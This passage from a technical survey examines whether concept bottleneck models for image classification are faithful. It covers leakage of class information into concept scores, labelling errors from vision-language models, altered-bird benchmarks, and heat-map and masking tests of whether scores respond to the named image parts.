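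The concept predictor was trained before the label predictor, so the class loss couldn't have put class information into the concept scores. The information came from how the probabilities vary. A probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four", and some digits lie closer to it than others. The "four" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86% accuracy. Sequential training therefore doesn't prevent leakage, which matters because most CBMs built on vision-language models use it.

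Joint training and an incomplete concept set make the problem worse. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the class depended on whether at least two of three concepts were true, but the model had scores for only two of them. A network given the true values of those two concepts reached an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.875, while the jointly trained CBM reached 0.999. Each of the CBM's two scores also predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75, even though the three concepts were independent in the data. Adding an unnamed third score to capture the missing concept didn't reliably help, because that score often didn't correspond to the concept.

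One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before it reaches the label predictor. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had nothing to do with the class. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores and fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, with rounded ones. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) introduced the hard CBM, which predicts the class from yes-or-no concept values. They also proposed a sidechannel, which Moreau and colleagues call a residual connection, to carry the information that the concepts lack.

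Rounding has limits too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. One such value only shows which side of a boundary an image is on, but many together can narrow down its position. A model can also still recognise the bird as a whole and produce its species' list of concepts. On CUB, Saralajew and colleagues rounded the displayed scores of a CEM and picked the species whose standard list of 112 concepts differed from them in the fewest places, which gave the right species 70.5% of the time.

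Leakage is also hard to notice, because it doesn't lower accuracy. Debole and colleagues look for it by starting with the concepts least correlated with the class. They train one classifier on the true values of those concepts and another on their predicted scores. If the second classifier is much more accurate, the scores contain information about the class that the concepts don't.

However, a model with low measured leakage can still be unfaithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark paper, reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for a CEM and 0.002 for ECBM, an energy-based design. ECBM's scores carry almost no extra information about the class because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. If predictions are supposed to depend only on the displayed scores, ECBM is worse than the ordinary CBM.

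Leakage can occur even when the concept scores are correct. Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a concept predictor that made no errors on a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes, but a label predictor trained on its scores still exploited leaked information.

### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

The experiments with digits and artificial data show that leakage can happen. Saralajew and colleagues tried to find out how much of the accuracy on CUB comes from information that its concepts don't express.

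The labels are part of the problem. The species-level labels match the annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. In about 64% of the mismatches, the annotator saw a concept that the species-level label marks as absent. Majority voting produces such errors whenever a feature appears in only a minority of a species' photographs, such as those of females.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well classifiers could identify the species from the concepts alone. They gave the classifiers the workers' yes-or-no annotations for each photograph. They couldn't use the species-level labels, because a classifier could look up the species from them. They tried logistic regression, a small neural network and boosted decision trees, and the best result was 37.5% accuracy. Widely used CBMs and CEMs exceed 70%. Even when a CBM was trained on the photograph-level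 annotations, a simple classifier could recover the species from its scores 57% of the time.

A faithful CBM might exceed 37.5%, because the annotations are noisy. A model trained on thousands of photographs can average out many of the workers' mistakes, and may judge the colour of a belly better than a single worker did. Its scores can also express how red a belly is, which a yes or a no can't. Saralajew and colleagues therefore use the figure as a rough reference, not a ceiling. A result well above it needs an explanation, which could partly be legitimate visual evidence.

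CEMs can classify well partly because their predictions bypass the displayed scores, which accounts for the gaps of 7 and 15 points described earlier. But with species-level labels, the displayed scores alone still gave about 70% accuracy, so they contained most of the class information.

To find out how it gets there, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of the image could affect each feature. Their concept predictor compares a concept with every location in the image and uses the best match as the score. With ResNet50, a standard backbone, the features at each location can reflect most or all of the image, so the score for a beak concept may depend on the wings or the background. With BagNet, the features at each location reflect only a small square of the 224 × 224 pixel image. They trained the concept predictors on species-level labels without any class loss, froze them and fitted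 a linear classifier to the scores.

| Backbone | Patch behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 96% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76% | 16% |

Species accuracy fell by 29 points when the model used patches of 33 pixels instead of the whole image, but concept accuracy fell by only 5. This suggests that much of the class information in ordinary scores comes from beyond a local patch, although a score based on one patch can still use the wrong one, such as the head for a belly concept. The smaller patches are harder to interpret because they also cut off shapes and patterns a person would need to see. BagNet may also differ from ResNet50 in other ways, and Saralajew and colleagues don't claim to have measured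 exactly how much each cause contributes.

The 43% that they describe as close to the 37.5% reference comes from a model trained on species-level labels, while the reference comes from photograph-level labels, which weakens the comparison. The same design trained on photograph-level labels reached only 25%.

The effect of the class loss is easier to interpret because the backbone stays the same. When Saralajew and colleagues trained BagNet-33 jointly on concepts and bird species, the accuracy of predicting species from its concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

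Class information can also enter through the overall size of the scores. In many CBMs, a score is the product of the length of the image's feature vector, the length of the concept's weight vector and the cosine of the angle between them. Only the angle measures how well the image matches the concept, but in an ordinary CBM on CUB the two lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores. When Saralajew and colleagues fixed both lengths, concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%, while species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%. They conclude that the lengths carried class information. The label predictor may also have had trouble learning from scores in a narrow range, so the drop in species accuracy may overstate how much information was lost.

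Saralajew and colleagues want researchers to identify the source of any extra accuracy before they credit it to the concepts. They don't want to remove every such source, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that some leakage is benign when the concept set is incomplete.

### Using fewer concepts per decision

Rebuilding the activations from random scores usually takes many scores at once. Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit how many concepts each class may use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is the average number of non-zero weights per class:

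NEC = (1/C) Σₖ Σⱼ 1{wₖⱼ ≠ 0},

where C is the number of classes and the term in braces counts 1 for every weight that isn't zero. To reach a target such as 5, they relax the penalty on the weights step by step, stop near the target and delete the smallest weights that remain. They chose 5 because a person can easily check five concepts.

The table shows class accuracy at an NEC of 5. The random models had between 512 and 4,096 scores to choose from.

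| Dataset and backbone | Random scores | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

On CIFAR-100, with a tight limit on concepts per class, the paper's own model, VLG-CBM, is 36 percentage points more accurate than a model with random concept scores. Its average lead over six limits from 5 to 30 concepts per class is only 19 points, mostly because the random model improves as the limit loosens. Accuracy is therefore a much better test of whether scores are more useful than arbitrary ones when the limit is tight.

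The last row is a serious exception. With a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, random scores reach 68.9% with five weights per class and beat the label-free CBM by 15 points. Perhaps this backbone separates the species so well that a few well-chosen random directions are nearly enough to tell them apart. The choice of directions is also wide, because each of the 200 species can use a different five of the 512 random scores. A prediction compares the scores of all 200 species, so it can depend on up to 1,000 weights and all 512 random scores. NEC limits how many concepts a person has to read to understand one class score, but it puts a much weaker limit on the information used in the final prediction.

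It also favours some designs over others. LM4CV, a CBM that connects every concept to every class, can reach an NEC of 5 only by having five concepts in total. It scored 14.6% on CIFAR-100, half the random model's score, but this result reflects the number of concepts more than their quality.

A short list of concepts is easier to check, and Srivastava and colleagues make a good case for reporting NEC alongside accuracy. But limiting NEC constrains only the label predictor's weights. Each of the five remaining scores can still contain extra information about the class, and none has to describe the image accurately.

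### Penalising leakage during training

Moreau and colleagues try to reduce the information in the scores themselves. Their model, f-CBM, takes an image and a text as input and adds a leakage loss to the usual joint training. For concept i, the loss is

[(Î(ĉᵢ; y) − Î(cᵢ; y)) / H(y)]².

This loss is the CTL measure with a square instead of the cut-off at zero. The hats on I mark estimates of mutual information that change smoothly with the scores, so training can reduce them step by step. The loss's weight starts at zero and increases gradually so that the model can learn the concepts first.

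f-CBM also has a more flexible label predictor, which passes each concept score through its own learned curve before adding the results. Parisini and colleagues had found that a label predictor too simple for the task can cause leakage, since the scores then have to make up for what it can't express. With the curves, the label predictor can handle a concept that matters only up to a certain level, and a reader can still plot how each concept affects each class.

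Most of the evidence comes from news articles with photographs, which the model sorts into sports, music, food and technology. Adding the leakage loss cut average task leakage by 73%, from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell from 98.18% to 97.97%. Information shared between concepts also fell, although the loss doesn't target it. Moreau and colleagues use the concept "athletic performance" as an example. Early in training, its scores differed clearly between articles on food, music and technology, though athletic performance shouldn't distinguish them. Later, the scores for these three groups nearly merged, while sports articles still scored higher.

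The loss of accuracy was small here partly because the task is easy, with 195 concepts to distinguish four very different topics. The results on birds were less favourable, even though Moreau and colleagues cut CUB from 200 species to 15 and added text descriptions generated from each bird's labelled attributes. With the smaller of two CLIP backbones, f-CBM reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 91.3% for a fine-tuned model without a bottleneck. Its leakage was 0.026, only slightly below the 0.032 of an independently trained CBM. With the larger backbone, f-CBM leaked more than the independent model (0.045 against 0.025), though it was 13 points more accurate.

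The leakage scores also need some caution because f-CBM trains on nearly the same quantity that the evaluation measures. The "true" concept values cᵢ for the birds and the news articles also rely on CLIP's similarities. If CLIP gives "white belly" a high similarity because it recognises the species, the class information is already in cᵢ and doesn't count as leakage. The loss is squared, so it even penalises a score for carrying less class information than CLIP's similarity does.

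## Do scores learned from other datasets or vision-language models match the image?

A trained label predictor can reach high class accuracy with meaningless concept scores, so the scores need their own test. This test matters most when the task's images have no concept labels. People who build CBMs can then learn the concepts from another dataset that has labels, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues did, or use a vision-language model to label the task's images, as label-free CBMs and VLG-CBM do. Schmalwasser and colleagues study how each option can produce scores that don't match the image.

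### Concepts from another dataset

Suppose a concept predictor learns "striped" from pictures of fabric and then scores pictures of birds. Striped feathers may not activate the backbone the way striped cloth does. This is a covariate shift, in which the kind of image changes but the meaning of the concept stays the same.

Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

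J(task) ≤ J(aux) + ½d + Ω + λ

- J(task) is the average absolute difference between the score and the true concept value on the task's images. This is the unknown error.
- J(aux) is the same error on the auxiliary dataset, the one with concept labels.
- d measures how much the two datasets differ in ways that could matter to a concept predictor. Take any two possible predictors and compare how often they disagree on each dataset; d is twice the largest gap that any pair produces. Two versions of "striped" might agree on every fabric and disagree on many birds, and the fabrics could never reveal which version was right.
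- Ω allows for the limited number of images. It shrinks as the datasets grow, and it rises with the flexibility of the predictor and the level of confidence required.
- λ is the combined error of the single predictor that does best on both datasets together. If no predictor works for both, a low error on fabrics promises nothing about birds.

They treat λ as negligible because the concept's meaning doesn't change. But the concept predictor is usually a linear function of frozen activations, and a shared meaning doesn't guarantee that one such function can detect stripes in both cloth and feathers.

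To estimate d, they train a simple classifier to tell from an image's activations which dataset the image came from. If the classifier is wrong on a share ε of the images, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2ε). A classifier that can only guess has ε = 0.5, which gives d = 0, and a perfect one gives d = 2. The estimate is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task's images.

The bound is a weak guarantee. If the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the images, d is 1, and the bound allows a concept error of 0.5 on top of J(aux), which is already the error of random guessing on a yes-or-no concept. The estimate of d is more useful for ranking candidate datasets. Across four versions of a synthetic dataset, Schmalwasser and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between the estimated d and the change in concept error from one version to another. They also compared CUB with Broden, after matching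 names such as "bill" and "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85, although two datasets give only four pairings.

The design may have produced part of this correlation. For each concept, the published procedure takes the positive examples from one dataset and the negative examples from the other. A predictor trained this way can succeed by recognising the dataset instead of the concept, especially when the datasets are easy to tell apart. A large d can also be a false alarm if the classifier separates the datasets by something irrelevant, such as the background.

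### Why some labelling errors cancel and others don't

Labelling the task's own images avoids the shift, but a vision-language model makes mistakes. Their effect depends on what they correlate with.

Let c be the true value of a concept, c̃ the surrogate label and ĉ the predicted score. For a linear concept predictor with a standard loss, such as squared error or cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to the average of (ĉ − label) × f(x), where f(x) is the list of backbone activations. Training on the surrogate labels stops when

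E[(ĉ − c̃) f(x)] = 0.

At that point, the gradient that the true labels would have given is

E[(ĉ − c) f(x)] = E[(ĉ − c̃) f(x)] + E[(c̃ − c) f(x)] = E[δ(x) f(x)],

where δ = c̃ − c is the labelling error. The trained predictor is also the best one for the true labels only if this last average is zero for every activation. It is zero if the labels are all correct, and also if the errors cancel out when multiplied by each activation.

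Schmalwasser and colleagues give the example of a model that reports a boat whenever it detects water. In an invented set of 100 photographs, 40 show water, 20 of those also show a boat, and the other 60 show neither. The backbone has one activation that is 1 when there is water and another that is 1 when there is a boat. The surrogate label is wrong on the 20 photographs of water without a boat, where δ = 1, so the average of δ times the water activation is 20/100 = 0.2. The concept predictor fits the surrogate labels perfectly by copying the water activation and ignoring the boat activation. Its "boat" score therefore indicates water, and more photographs of the same kind would not fix this.

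Now suppose instead that the labels are 0.5 too high on half of the photographs of each kind and 0.5 too low on the other half. The total error is 50 instead of 20, but the errors average to zero for boats, empty water and dry land, so a least-squares fit still learns to copy the boat activation.

Random flips of yes-or-no labels don't fully cancel out, because flipping a true "yes" can only lower the label. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, photographs with a boat have an average label of 0.75 and the rest average 0.25. Scores learned from these labels move towards 0.5, so they are wrong as probabilities, but a cut-off of 0.5 still separates boats from everything else. Schmalwasser and colleagues use such flips as their example of harmless noise, which is right for the yes-or-no answer but not for the exact score.

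They propose measuring both the size of the labelling errors and their correlation with each activation. On the synthetic data and on 50 of the CUB concepts, the errors of three widely used labelling models correlated significantly with the activations, whereas random flips did not. Unlike the estimate of d, these measurements require true concept labels, which the surrogate labels were supposed to replace, so a sample would have to be labelled by hand.

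### The Elements experiment

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested both kinds of failure on Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, colour and texture, such as a red striped square. They trained a small convolutional network to recognise the objects in images containing several of them, then froze it as the backbone. The CBMs' task was to sort images of single objects into 36 classes.

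Four of the concept predictors learned from correct labels on different kinds of images: the task's own images, images of several objects that all share the concept, images in which at least one object has the concept, and abstract patterns that look nothing like the task's images. The other four learned from the task's own images with imperfect labels. One used the true labels with 25% random errors, and the other three used labels from CLIP, DINOv3 (another model that can compare images with text) or the object detector Grounding DINO.

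The researchers trained a label predictor on each CBM's scores in the usual way. They also tried an oracle label predictor, which applies the correct rule for deriving the class from the true concepts. The oracle can't adapt to wrong scores, so it does well only if the scores mean roughly what their names suggest. The table's last column gives the cosine similarity between the learned concept directions and those learned from the full set of true labels, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

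| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Class accuracy, learned label predictor | Class accuracy, oracle | Similarity of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task images | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% | 0.97 |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 89% | 100% | 85% | 0.57 |
| Abstract patterns | 77% | 100% | 21% | 0.47 |
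| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% | 0.02 |
| CLIP labels | 56% | 99% | 54% | 0.05 |
| DINOv3 labels | 58% | 100% | 78% | 0.05 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 85% | 100% | 4% | 0.02 |

The learned label predictor is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy does not show how the rows differ. The concepts learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on such patterns, and a developer who checked only these two accuracies would find nothing wrong. With the oracle as the label predictor, class accuracy falls to 21% for these concepts and to 4% for Grounding DINO's labels, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing.

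Concept accuracy is a poor guide to the oracle's results because most concepts are absent from any one image. If the 36 classes are all the combinations of shape, colour and texture, there are at least ten concepts, and only three apply to a given object. A predictor that always output "absent" would then be right at least 70% of the time.

This may explain the second row, where the directions are nearly perfect but concept accuracy is only 70%. Several red objects probably activate the backbone more strongly than one does, so a cut-off learned from them would be too high for a single red object. The predictor would output "no", but red could still have the highest score of any colour. That would be enough for the oracle if it compares scores rather than yes-or-no outputs.

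Grounding DINO has the opposite problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that it mostly failed to detect the concepts, apart from a few such as "triangle" and "blue", which it labelled perfectly. A detector that rarely finds a concept will be right about most absent ones, which probably accounts for much of the 85%. But if the labels for "striped" are nearly all "no", the concept predictor has almost no examples of stripes to learn from. CLIP's labels give a lower concept accuracy, 56%, but the oracle does far better with them. CLIP similarities have no natural cut-off between "yes" and "no", and their order can be informative even when the cut-off is badly placed.

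The proposed correlation measure gets this comparison wrong. Averaged over concepts, the correlation between errors and activations was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is the preferred labeller by this criterion, although its labels led to by far the worst oracle accuracy. The three values are very close, and there are also reasons to expect the measure to miss this failure. It averages over all activations, so a strong link with a few important ones can disappear among many weak ones. A correlation also ignores the average error, which the gradient includes:

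E[δ f] = Cov(δ, f) + E[δ] E[f].

A detector that misses most concepts has a large negative average error. The correlation may help explain why a set of labels went wrong, but these results don't support using it to choose between labellers.

Low similarity in the last column is not evidence that two predictors measure different things, though high similarity is good evidence that they measure the same thing. In the row with randomly wrong labels, the concepts are 98% accurate and the oracle reaches 98%, yet the learned directions are almost perpendicular to the reference ones. This is possible because different weights can produce the same scores. If two activations always have equal values, a predictor that uses only the first will give the same scores as one that uses only the second, although their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular. Real activations overlap less neatly,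 and fitting noisy labels can add weight in directions along which the images hardly vary. The near-zero values for CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO therefore shouldn't count against them.

Elements makes it possible to check every score, but it is an unusually hard test for models trained on photographs. Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's failure to the dataset's geometric shapes on white backgrounds. The 4% shows how completely a label predictor can hide bad concepts, but not how often the detector fails on birds.

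### Labels for photographs

Selvaraj, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave an early diagnosis of this problem for photographs in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models*. They used CLIP similarities as scores for expert-defined concepts, trained a linear label predictor on them, and compared the scores with the experts' labels.

| Dataset | Concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
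|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (birds) | 312 | 24.4% | 75.8% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 85 | 49.0% | 90.1% |
| RIVAL (everyday objects and animals) | 18 | 58.9% | 95.6% |

Class accuracy was within four points of a classifier without concepts on all three datasets. The low concept accuracies need careful interpretation, for the same reason as on Elements. CUB's 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, such as leg colour. If a bird has about one attribute from each group, always answering "no" would be right about 90% of the time. An accuracy of 24% therefore depends as much on how similarities are turned into answers as on what CLIP can recognise.

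The highest-scoring concepts for single images are more informative, because they don't depend on a cut-off. For one red bird, CLIP scored "a red coloured breast" at 0.294 and "a red coloured eye" at 0.290, and its top eight concepts also included a red wing. After Selvaraj and colleagues trained an extra layer on some human labels, the top eight included a black eye and a black wing instead. They conclude that CLIP tends to assign a bird's main colour to all of its parts. For a chimpanzee, CLIP's top eight included hooves, tusks and horns, with almost identical scores.

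The more recent *CHOQOLATE* reports the same sort of entanglement in a dataset of cats, dogs and cars. CLIP's similarities for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" were strongly correlated, and the "tail" score was high even for pictures that show only a cat's face. This error is like the boat problem. It occurs when the image contains a cat, and any good backbone has activations that respond to cats. Label-free CBMs standardise the similarities, but this can't remove an error that varies with the image's content.

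Debole and colleagues compared several labellers on Shapes3d, CelebA and CUB. They used the experts' own list of concepts for each dataset so that a strange list from a language model couldn't affect the result. Shapes3d has computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, such as "red wall", and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA has photographs of celebrities with 39 attributes, and the task is to predict the recorded gender. The table gives precision, the share of assigned labels that are right, followed by recall, the share of the experts' labels that the labeller recovers.

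| Labeller | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No labeller is best on every dataset. All three do badly on Shapes3d, even though its concepts are simple colours and shapes. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images are too unlike the models' training data, which fits the results on Elements. On CelebA, some of the disagreement may be reasonable, since the attributes include "attractive" and "big nose".

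The high values on CUB may overstate how well the scores match the image. LLaVA-Phi3, a small model that answers questions about images, received the class name in its prompt before each question about a concept. The CUB labels describe species, so a model that has learned what a cardinal looks like could answer correctly without using the picture. If Debole and colleagues also kept VLG-CBM's restriction to the concepts listed for each class, and used the experts' list for each species, Grounding DINO could make almost no false detections. To get yes-or-no labels from CLIP, they trained a classifier on its embeddings for each concept, so the CLIP row doesn't measure the raw similarities that label-free CBMs use.

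They then trained CBMs with each kind of label. On CUB, the label-free CBM predicted the species almost as well as one trained on expert labels, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.68 against 0.69. Its concepts were far worse, with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.25 against 0.91. VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free model, at 0.79, but a lower species score of 0.60. On Shapes3d, the label-free CBM detected the red pill with an F1 of 0.96, but its concept score was only 0.31.

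The absolute values of the concept scores are hard to interpret. Random scores would give an area under the curve of 0.5, and an area of 0.25 would mean that reversing the model's answers gives a fairly good predictor. It is unlikely that so many models learned their concepts backwards, so the calculation may differ from the usual one. The gap between models trained on expert labels and the others is still large and consistent.

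Debole and colleagues note that larger vision-language models might label better, at a higher cost. Newer labellers could also do better than the ones tested. But the results show that a labeller's performance on one kind of image is a poor guide to its performance on another, so anyone who relies on surrogate labels should check them by hand on a sample of the task's own images.

### Swapping one attribute of a bird

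On ordinary photographs, a model that infers concepts from the species usually gives the same answers as one that detects them. To tell the two apart, *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) introduced images of altered birds, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Alshami and colleagues later adopted these images for *CBM-Bench*.

An image generator prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images together from the same random noise, one of the altered blue jay and one of a bird that is easy to draw with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the two predictions wherever these were similar. They loosened this link as the images took shape, and kept only the blue jay image.

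For each combination of bird and attribute, the researchers generated 500 images, asked a vision-language model which attribute was present, and kept the 50 images with the most confident correct answers. Volunteers then checked a sample for each attribute, and the researchers dropped attributes that were clearly visible less than 90% of the time. This left 38,400 images covering 33 species and 768 combinations. In a separate test, people identified the new attribute 94% of the time.

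The table shows how often models trained on CUB predicted the new attribute and how often they still predicted the one it had replaced. A model whose predictions matched the image would score high in the first column of results and low in the second.

| Model | Training labels | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, independent | Species | 41% | 48% | 97% |
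| CBM, joint | Species | 34% | 46% | 97% |
| CBM, independent | Photograph | 33% | 26% | 85% |
| CBM, joint | Photograph | 27% | 33% | 86% |
| CEM | Species | 46% | 13% | 81% |
| People | – | 94% | 3% | 83% |

Every model detected the new attribute less than 50% of the time, which Bader and colleagues emphasise is below chance. That comparison is too harsh, because a model that often predicts "no" will score below a coin flip. One CBM, with a separate network for each concept, predicted the new attribute 0.4% of the time and never predicted the old one, so it seems to have predicted "no" for nearly everything.

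Comparing the two columns for each model is more useful. Both CBMs trained on species-level labels report the old attribute more often than the new one, although the old one is no longer in the image. For one altered blue jay, the model returned exactly the list of concepts for an ordinary blue jay. Independent training doesn't prevent this, because training on species-level labels still rewards recognising the species. With labels for each photograph, the independently trained CBM reports the new attribute slightly more often than the old one.

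This CEM detects changed attributes much better than the one in *CBM-Bench*, which predicted the old attribute more often than the new one. This CEM also matches the species' standard concepts less often, with a concept accuracy on CUB of 81%, compared with 96% for the CEM in *CBM-Bench*.

Some of the errors could occur because the images are synthetic. Volunteers also found that for 6 of the 33 species, at most half of the altered images still looked like the species. But unfamiliar images alone would not explain why a model predicts the removed attribute more often than the one people can plainly see.

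Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and similar models directly. The models chose the best-fitting phrase from a group, such as all the crown colours, or "none". Random choice would pick the new attribute 9.3% of the time. A large version of CLIP picked it 45.5% of the time, but still picked the old attribute about 27% of the time, nearly three times the chance rate. The best model, EVA-CLIP, picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people.

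CLIP's similarities therefore contain information about the parts of a bird, but they are also strongly biased towards what is typical of its species. The activations that identify a blue jay also predict when the label for its crown will be wrong, so a CBM trained on these similarities can learn the labelling errors as easily as the correct crown colour.

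## Does a score respond to the part of the image it names?

When a CBM gives a blue jay with a yellow crown the same scores as an ordinary blue jay, the crown didn't determine the crown score, but the error doesn't show which pixels did. Researchers use two kinds of grounding test to find out. A localisation test checks whether the evidence for a concept peaks on the part the concept names. A removal test hides that part and checks whether the score falls.

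### How the tests work and what they miss

A localisation test needs a map of the image regions that affect a concept's score and an annotation of where the part is. Most CBMs average the backbone's features over the whole image before they score any concept, so researchers have to estimate the map. The usual method, Grad-CAM, uses the last layer that still has a spatial grid. It measures how strongly each feature channel affects the score, sums the channels weighted by that effect, keeps the positive values and enlarges the coarse grid to the size of the image. The concept "white belly" passes if the map's highest value is on or near the belly.

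A heat map is an estimate and can be wrong. The heat-map methods in *CBM-Bench* ranked the same models in nearly unrelated orders. Even an accurate map describes positions in the feature grid, not in the photograph. In a deep network, the features at the belly's position can contain information from the head, so the map can highlight the belly when the evidence comes from the head.

A removal test changes the pixels directly, so it needs no heat map. Its main problem is that any mask disrupts the image. A black rectangle looks like nothing in the training data and may lower many scores at once, so a drop means little unless hiding a similar area elsewhere lowers the score less. A small drop can also mislead. Hiding one of a bird's wings may leave the other visible, which can keep the score high. A probability that drops from 0.999 to 0.98 seems almost unchanged, although its logit has fallen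 from 6.9 to 3.9.

### Early evidence

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew heat maps for CBMs trained on CUB in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the methods they tried highlighted the leg. Both results held for joint and independent training, so training the concept predictor without the class loss didn't solve the problem.

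A single heat map can also make a concept score seem more faithful than it is. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* that different concepts often had similar maps. In one photograph of a sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar. Someone who saw only the map for the breast might conclude that the model had used the right evidence. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) cautions that such findings may depend on the dataset, and that concepts labelled for each image need a separate test.

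In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) masked parts of images. For label-free CBMs on CUB, they found almost no difference between masking the relevant part and masking an irrelevant one. For CEMs and a probabilistic variant on CUB, neither kind of mask changed concept accuracy by more than 3.5 points, according to a summary by Saralajew and colleagues. Raman and colleagues had thought these models might do better because they represent each concept more richly. Accuracy can miss changes in the scores, because it changes only when a score crosses the cut-off.

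### The Concept Trustworthiness Score

Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) turned these observations into a benchmark in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They crop each CUB photograph to the bird, draw a heat map for a concept and place a window of 90 × 90 pixels around its hottest point. The concept scores a hit if the annotated part lies inside the window. The Concept Trustworthiness Score (CTS) is the share of hits among the images that show the concept, averaged over all C concepts:

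CTS = (1/C) Σⱼ (hits for concept j / images showing concept j).

The ordinary CBM scored between 11.7% and 26.2% with eight backbones. On a 224 × 224 image, a common input size, the window covers about 16% of the picture, so a window placed at random would find a given part roughly one time in six. The three transformer backbones did no better than that, scoring 11.7% to 13.7%. Their scores may be low partly because the heat maps work poorly on transformers. In one example, though, a removal test supported the heat map, which placed "gray forehead" on the bird's underside. Removing the whole head lowered the concept's probability only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

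Huang and colleagues suspect that average pooling is the cause, because it mixes features from all over the image before the concept predictor receives them. Their model, ProtoCBM, compares each learned prototype with every location and keeps the best match. Trained without location labels but with extra losses that keep the feature grid aligned with the image, it scored 63% to 71% on convolutional backbones and 42% to 47% on transformers.

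That success may depend on how the map is made. Huang and colleagues used ProtoCBM's own prototype maps for ProtoCBM and Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, for the older models. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) retested ProtoCBM in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* with a CLIP backbone and used Grad-CAM for every model. ProtoCBM scored 27.6% on CUB, compared with 56.2% for an ordinary sequential CBM. The backbone, the cropping and the type of map all differed between the two studies, so their CTS values aren't comparable.

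### Label-free models and CLIP

*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested label-free CBMs by comparing heat maps with hand-drawn points and boxes. The researchers then blacked out the box around each concept that was present and compared the concept's score before and after. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the label-free CBMs' scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

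This suggests weak dependence on the part, but the percentage is hard to interpret because Jeon and colleagues passed each score through a sigmoid first. Suppose a standardised score falls from 1 to 0.6. The sigmoid turns these into 0.73 and 0.65, so the score appears to keep 88% of its value. If it fell to 0, the average for the training images, it would still appear to keep 68%. The deletion measure also has no control mask, so even the small fall may come partly from adding a black box to the image rather than from hiding the part.

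Jeon and colleagues also found that VLG-CBM, which learns from an object detector's boxes, based its decisions on concepts present in the image more often than the original label-free CBM did. But its heat maps were worse at locating those concepts.

CLIP's score for a part can also fail to reflect whether the part is in the image. In the CUB experiment in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, CLIP's average similarity to a part's name was 15.6 for images of the right species, whether or not they showed the part, and 12.7 for images of a second species that lacks it. Framing may partly explain why the score was no lower when the part was missing, since those images were more often close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores.

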